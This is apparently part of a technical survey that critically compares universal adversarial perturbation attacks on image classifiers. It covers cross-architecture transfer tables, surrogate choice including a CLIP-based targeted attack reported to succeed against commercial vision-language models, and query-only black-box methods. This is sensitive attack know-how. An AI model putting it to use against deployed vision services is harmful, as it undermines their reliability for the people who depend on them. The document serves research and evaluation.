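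Published comparisons control the number of gradient evaluations less often than any other condition. With 10,000 images and 20 passes, SPGD makes 200,000 evaluations, counting one per image. SGA makes 800,000 on VGG-16. For every batch, DM-UAP takes ten steps on the network's weights, ten on the images and one on $v$, for a total of 4.2 million evaluations, or 21 times as many as SPGD. Its average fooling rate is about 4 points higher than SPGD's. A fair test would give SPGD with momentum the same number of evaluations, either through more passes or through several restarts, keeping the best perturbation.

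All methods should also attack the same network weights with the same preprocessing, and the paper should report the network's clean accuracy so that others can check they have the same network.

Finally, each method needs several runs with different random seeds. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* is one of the few papers that report the spread between runs. For attacks on networks other than the one used for crafting, the spread ranges from about 0.5 to 2.4 points. White-box rates seem to vary somewhat less. If each network's rate varies by one point between runs, an average over five networks varies by $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ points, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.63. SGA's published lead of 1.05 points over AT-UAP is less than twice that, so single runs can't show which is stronger.

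## How well do the perturbations transfer to other architectures?

White-box fooling rates apply when the attacker can compute gradients on the target network. An attacker without that access can compute $v$ on a different network, called a surrogate model, and use it against the target. Transfer is how well $v$ fools the target.

### Six networks against each other

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured transfer in 2016 with their usual 10,000 crafting images and maximum-norm budget of 10. They computed one perturbation on each of six networks and tested each one on all six. Each row of the table shows one perturbation, and the last column gives its average fooling rate on the other five networks.

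| Computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
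| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 47.1% |

Even the lowest entry, 39.2%, is three times the fooling rate of uniform random noise with the same budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues highlight the VGG-19 perturbation, which fools every other network on more than 53% of images, though VGG-16's does slightly better. They conclude that adding the VGG-19 perturbation to a new image is likely to fool an unknown network. The average is 61%, so "likely" here means somewhat better than even odds on networks of the same period.

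Perturbations transfer best between networks with similar architectures. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in their number of layers, and each one's perturbation fools the other on about 73% of images. Rates are similar between CaffeNet and VGG-F, two shallow networks in the style of AlexNet. VGG-F is less similar to VGG-16, despite the name, and its perturbation fools VGG-16 on only 42% of images.

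Transfer also depends on direction. VGG-16's perturbation fools VGG-F on 63.4% of images, 21 points more than in the opposite direction. A high white-box fooling rate doesn't help predict which perturbations transfer well. The perturbations for VGG-F and CaffeNet lose 43 points on average on other networks, while VGG-16's loses 16.

### A borrowed perturbation can beat a network's own

Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the same kind of test on three networks, using their singular vector perturbations, 64 images and the same budget. Their table has the source networks in the columns, so the version here swaps rows and columns to match the table above.

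| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The perturbation made on VGG-19 fools VGG-16 on 60% of images, while VGG-16's own perturbation fools it on only 52%. The VGG-19 perturbation also fools ResNet-50 more often than ResNet-50's own does (47% against 44%). This can happen because the method maximises the disturbance in one hidden layer without using the fooling rate, so a network's own singular vector is not necessarily the best attack on that network.

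The result may also depend on the particular weights. When the Moscow students repeated the single-network experiment in 2018 with PyTorch's versions of the networks, the best perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 each fooled its own network on 56% of images, so VGG-19 no longer had an advantage.

### Gradient methods on five networks

Liu and colleagues ran the original algorithm, SPGD and SGA on five networks with a budget of 10/255 and 10,000 crafting images. Their published averages include the source network, but the next table excludes it. For SGA on AlexNet, the average is 61.7% with AlexNet's own 97.2% included and 52.8% without it. The table's AT-UAP column gives Li and colleagues' published figures, which Liu and colleagues reprint.

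| Computed on | Original algorithm | SPGD | SGA | AT-UAP | SGA with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30.5% | 46.5% | 52.8% | 50.2% | 53.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.7% | 63.0% | 69.3% | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 40.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| VGG-19 | 40.9% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 58.9% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 62.4% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Average | 41.9% | 56.1% | 62.0% | 60.4% | 63.9% |

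SGA leads SPGD by 5.9 points on other networks, compared with 2.5 on the source network. The choice of loss also matters slightly more on other networks. SPGD does equally well with the logit loss and the clipped cross-entropy on the source network, but for perturbations made on VGG-16, the logit loss raises its rate on GoogLeNet from 45.0% to 54.1%. Averaged over all sources and targets, the logit loss gives SPGD an advantage of 1.4 points, which disappears with SGA.

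GoogLeNet was the worst source in 2016, but here it is the best for SPGD and both versions of SGA, and second to ResNet-152 for the other two methods. The newer algorithms only partly explain the change, because the original algorithm's results also changed. Its VGG-16 perturbation fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images in 2016 but 29.4% in Liu and colleagues' re-run. Different pretrained weights or preprocessing could explain the drop. Whatever the cause, the 2016 table doesn't establish that VGG networks make good surrogates in general.

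The networks that are hardest to fool have also changed. In 2016, VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the two hardest targets, but with SGA, perturbations from the other networks fool VGG-16 on 80.5% of images on average and ResNet-152 on 46.3%. The average for a source network also depends on whether the targets include similar architectures. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 fool the other networks on 60.7% of images on average, but that includes 93.1% on VGG-19, and the average on the remaining three is 49.9%.

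DM-UAP should in principle improve transfer, because slightly altering a network's weights is a mild form of switching to a different network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that it transfers better than earlier methods on ImageNet. But altering the weights doesn't change the architecture, so it reproduces only some of the differences between the source network and a new target.

### Sparse perturbations and the choice of target

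Kuvshinova and colleagues tested transfer between nine newer networks. Their sparse singular vectors, which change 5% of the pixels by up to the full range, fool other networks on 53.6% of images on average. The dense ones, which change each pixel by at most 10/255, fool them on 21.6%. Both kinds were computed from 256 images.

The next table covers the sparse attack. "As source" is the average result of a network's perturbation on the eight other networks, and "as target" is the average result of the other eight networks' perturbations on that network.

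| Network | Own perturbation | As source | As target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 89.1% | 44.9% | 82.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1% | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2% | 51.7% | 10.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.0% | 65.6% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.6% | 50.5% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 94.8% | 52.5% | 80.5% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 94.4% | 47.1% | 88.3% |
| DeiT-B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 23.0% |
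| ViT-B | 52.5% | 62.1% | 29.8% |

The fooling rate depends far more on the target network than on the source. Average fooling rates range from 45% to 66% across sources and from 10% to 89% across targets. A perturbation computed on EfficientNet-B3 fools that network on only 15% of images but fools ResNet-101 on 77%.

Kuvshinova and colleagues' conclusion that attacks made on transformers and EfficientNets transfer best is doubtful. Inception-v3 has the highest average as a source, and the EfficientNets' averages are inflated because each one excludes the source model itself, and EfficientNets are the hardest targets. EfficientNet-B3 averages 51.7% as a source and ResNet-101 averages 50.5%, but on the seven targets that both attacked, ResNet-101 averages 56.3% and EfficientNet-B3 48.1%.

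These rates might also reflect a general sensitivity to black and white dots. Kuvshinova and colleagues compare the sparse attack with dense universal attacks, which doesn't show how ResNet-101 responds to the same number of black and white pixels in random places. I expect some of the 89% to come from the dots alone, since perturbations from eight quite different networks all fool ResNet-101 on at least 76% of images.

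Differences in input size further complicate the numbers. When source and target take images of different sizes, Kuvshinova and colleagues crop the perturbation or pad it with zeros. A pattern made for 224-by-224 images then leaves about 44% of a 299-by-299 Inception-v3 input unchanged. In the dense table, perturbations from DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152 oddly reach 90% and 88% on Inception-v3, while those from the other six sources reach between 10% and 24%. Padding can't fully explain the gap, because most of those six perturbations were padded too.

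### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Ye and colleagues tested FG-UAP on DeiT, a family of vision transformers in three sizes. These are the fooling rates of perturbations made on three convolutional networks:

| Computed on | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-S | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.9% | 48.8% | 39.5% | 29.9% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 73.1% | 59.6% | 49.0% | 32.3% | 22.0% | 14.8% |
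| VGG-16 | 93.5% | 56.7% | 45.8% | 25.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

The larger the transformer, the less the perturbations affect it. Their fooling rates on DeiT-B, the largest, barely exceed the 8% to 13% that random noise achieves on convolutional networks. The highest rate on any transformer was 36.8%, even counting perturbations made on other transformers. Perturbations made on transformers do transfer well to convolutional networks, especially AlexNet and the VGGs. The sparse attack has the same asymmetry, with ViT-B's perturbation fooling ResNet-101 on 98% of images and ResNet-101's fooling ViT-B on 23%.

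Xu and Singh also had to exclude the transformer when they tested whether their rotation-robust perturbations transfer. A perturbation transferred between their convolutional networks still fooled the target network on more than 60% of images after at least 65% of random transformations. But the test covered few architectures, because they used only four convolutional networks and three were versions of Inception-v3, one trained normally, one on rotated images and one on flipped images.

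### Computing on several networks at once

Liu and colleagues also computed perturbations on AlexNet and VGG-16 together, again with a budget of 10/255, and tested them on other networks. Averaging the two networks' losses requires gradients from both at each step, which doubles the computation, or more than doubles it if the added network is the larger one. The table gives their SGA results on three networks, alongside the results for single surrogates.

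| Computed on | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.0% | 60.6% | 35.3% |
| VGG-16 | 53.7% | 93.1% | 48.8% |
| AlexNet and VGG-16 | 66.2% | 88.5% | 51.0% |
| GoogLeNet | – | 79.1% | 55.7% |

Against GoogLeNet, the pair gains 12 points over the better of the two single surrogates. It gains only 2 on ResNet-152, where GoogLeNet alone is a better surrogate than the pair. On VGG-19 it loses almost 5, because VGG-16 alone was already a near-perfect substitute. Adding a network can therefore help, but picking the right single one can help more, and an attacker who can't test on the target has no reliable way to pick it.

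Using two surrogate networks instead of one also shrinks SGA's lead over SPGD on unseen networks, from 5.9 points to 2.8, although only the second figure includes ResNet-50 as a target. One reading is that SGA and the second surrogate partly correct the same weakness.

### Why perturbations transfer, and why they fail to

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that image networks of every architecture learn to detect low-level patterns such as edges, so edge-like noise disturbs any of them. Their evidence is that the VGG-19 perturbation, which comes from an early layer and looks clearly edge-like, is the most effective on all three of their networks. Two of the three are VGG networks whose early layers have the same structure, so this is weak support for a claim about networks in general. The dense singular vectors of Kuvshinova and colleagues also come from early layers but transfer poorly across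 nine newer networks, at about 20% on average without the two odd Inception-v3 entries.

Ye and colleagues limit the idea to convolutional networks, which may share a vulnerability that attention-based networks lack. This fits the low rates on DeiT. But perturbations made on a transformer also have a large effect on convolutional networks, which would be unexpected if perturbations worked by exploiting weaknesses that source and target share. The asymmetry makes more sense if many kinds of fine pattern easily disturb convolutional networks, whichever network the pattern was made on. That explanation also fits the large differences between targets in the sparse results, though none of these experiments was designed to test it.

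Liu and colleagues explain failed transfer as a form of overfitting to the surrogate. They expect a perturbation at a sharp optimum to weaken on a new network just as it does on new images, but they don't measure the sharpness of any optimum. Their evidence is that SGA, which is designed to escape sharp optima, transfers better than SPGD.

SGA's gain over SPGD is larger on other networks than on the source network, but there is also much more room for improvement there. On the source network, SPGD fails on only 7.2% of images, and SGA removes about a third of those failures. On other networks, SPGD fails on 43.9%, and SGA removes about 13% of those failures. These results are compatible with the flat-optimum explanation, and equally compatible with SGA simply finding a stronger $v$. To distinguish between these explanations, one could compare the transfer of SPGD and SGA perturbations that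 have equal white-box rates.

The 2026 theory of Jin and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes that surrogate and target have the same architecture.

### One public model as the surrogate

All the ImageNet surrogates above were trained on the same images as their targets, but an attacker may not have such a network. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, which uses only a public copy of CLIP and public images. CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP can classify images using any list of labels by choosing the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector.

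UnivIntruder computes a targeted universal perturbation. The attacker supplies the name of the target class $t$ and the names of the other classes. For a crafting image $x$ with label $y$, the method compares the shift that $v$ causes in the image vector with the shift from one label to the other in the text vectors:

$$s_t = \cos\big(E_I(x+v) - E_I(x),\ E_T(t) - E_T(y)\big).$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are the two encoders. The method scores every other class in the same way and uses a cross-entropy loss to raise $s_t$ relative to those scores. It uses shifts because the crafting images may have a bias, such as a blue tint, that the target's images lack. If the tint moves $E_I(x+v)$ and $E_I(x)$ by the same amount, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This requires the tint and the perturbation to act on the image vector independently, which Xu, Dai and colleagues assume.

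As printed, the loss uses the raw cosines as logits. They lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes the target's probability can't exceed about 0.7%. The weight $1 - p_t$ from the targeted cross-entropy therefore stays above 0.99, so every image counts almost equally, much as with the logit loss.

The method also applies random transformations to each perturbed image, including small rotations, small shifts and three blank rectangles, so that $v$ can't depend on how CLIP responds to one exact input. For ImageNet, the crafting images come from the larger ImageNet-21K, excluding the 1,000 classes that the target models classify images into. The optimisation takes 5,000 steps with batches of 64.

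Xu, Dai and colleagues compare it with CGNC, which trains a generator to produce a different perturbation for each image, and with CleanSheet, which computes one universal perturbation on several convolutional surrogates trained on the target's own data. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that the target classifies as the chosen class.

| Target family | UnivIntruder (CLIP) | CGNC (ResNet-50) | CGNC (CLIP) | CleanSheet |
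|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 85.0% | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| DenseNet | 80.1% | 88.4% | 45.3% | 70.4% |
| ResNet | 77.2% | 80.9% | 22.1% | 63.0% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 56.9% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 80.8% | 33.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT | 63.4% | 27.5% | 60.7% | 24.7% |
| Swin | 40.8% | 49.1% | 10.7% | 27.6% |
| Average | 69.7% | 66.9% | 28.2% | 52.9% |

The 85% figure is for MobileNet, but even the average is unusually high for a targeted attack. By comparison, when the sea-lion perturbation from 2020 was transferred from VGG-16 to GoogLeNet, GoogLeNet classified 0.02% of images as sea lions. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, UnivIntruder's advantage over CGNC is small on average and comes from the ViT and ShuffleNet targets. CGNC's average falls to 28.2% when it also has to use CLIP, which supports the main claim of Xu, Dai and colleagues that their method can use a surrogate with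 different training data and existing methods mostly can't.

CGNC with CLIP still does well on ViT, at 60.7%. The copy of CLIP that Xu, Dai and colleagues used has a vision transformer as its image encoder, so some of UnivIntruder's success on ViT probably comes from the choice of surrogate. On Swin, a transformer with a different design, the rate drops to 40.8%. CleanSheet, which combines several convolutional surrogates, does little against either kind of transformer.

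The main reservation is that UnivIntruder's default perturbation budget is 32/255, more than three times the usual limit. On CIFAR-10, reducing it to 16/255 lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. Ten volunteers judged 32.7% of the images abnormal at 32/255. At 16/255, nearly all of them rated the images as normal, and they found no visible perturbation in 64.5% of cases. Xu, Dai and colleagues used 16/255 when they submitted 100 images to each of several commercial image-search services and vision-language models. They report success rates of up to 84% for the search services and up to 80% for the vision-language models.

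### When the target only answers queries

An attacker who can submit images to the target model and read its outputs does not need a surrogate. Methods for this setting must search for $v$ without gradients, and their published tests are small compared with those of gradient-based methods.

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps 50 candidate perturbations, scores each by how many images the network misclassifies, and builds the next generation by mixing the better candidates and changing some values at random. It penalizes candidates whose norm exceeds a limit, which shrinks during the run. The attack ran for 64 generations against GoogLeNet on batches of 64 images, with a new batch every four generations. That comes to about 1,000 images and roughly 205,000 image queries.

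The resulting perturbation lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. On networks not used in the search, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and ViT-B/16's from 81.1% to 58.2%. The drop was larger on ResNet-50 than on GoogLeNet, which suggests that the perturbation acts more like general noise than like an attack on GoogLeNet's specific weaknesses. The search history also supports this, because the search mostly made the noise smaller without weakening it. The misclassification rate was already 51.6% in the first generation and 54.7% in the last, while the perturbation's norm fell from about 110 to 40 on the scale of the network's normalised inputs.

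Wang and colleagues claim to outperform existing universal attacks, but they compare their method with an earlier evolutionary one, which took 1,408 generations to reach 44.6% on GoogLeNet with a much more visible pattern. Shafahi and colleagues had already lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 19.8% using gradient steps with a maximum-norm budget of 10. Wang and colleagues' perturbation is in the same size range, since its mean squared error is below 50 on the 0–255 scale, which allows an $L_2$ norm of up to about 2,740.

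Zeroth-order methods instead estimate the gradient from loss values. They move $v$ a small distance $\beta$ in a direction $e$ and measure the slope, $(J(v + \beta e) - J(v))/\beta$. Doing this for each of the $d$ pixel values takes $d + 1$ evaluations per image. The algorithm in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (Rando, Traoré et al., 2025) computes this full estimate only occasionally. In between, it updates the estimate using slopes along a few random directions, which need fewer evaluations. These directions are perpendicular to each other to avoid redundant measurements.

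The method was tested on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixel values, against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Each perturbation had to work on images of only one digit (4, 9 or 1), a narrower goal than finding one perturbation for all classes. With ten million function evaluations per run, the classifier's accuracy fell faster than with competing zeroth-order methods.

The number of evaluations grows quickly with image size. On ImageNet, one full estimate over 10,000 images would take 1.5 billion evaluations, 150 times the whole MNIST budget, and even 500 images would take 75 million. The nudges are also a practical obstacle. Rando and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.00001, while one step of an 8-bit image on a 0–1 pixel scale is about 0.004. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round the nudge away, and one that returns only a label would give no slope to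 measure.
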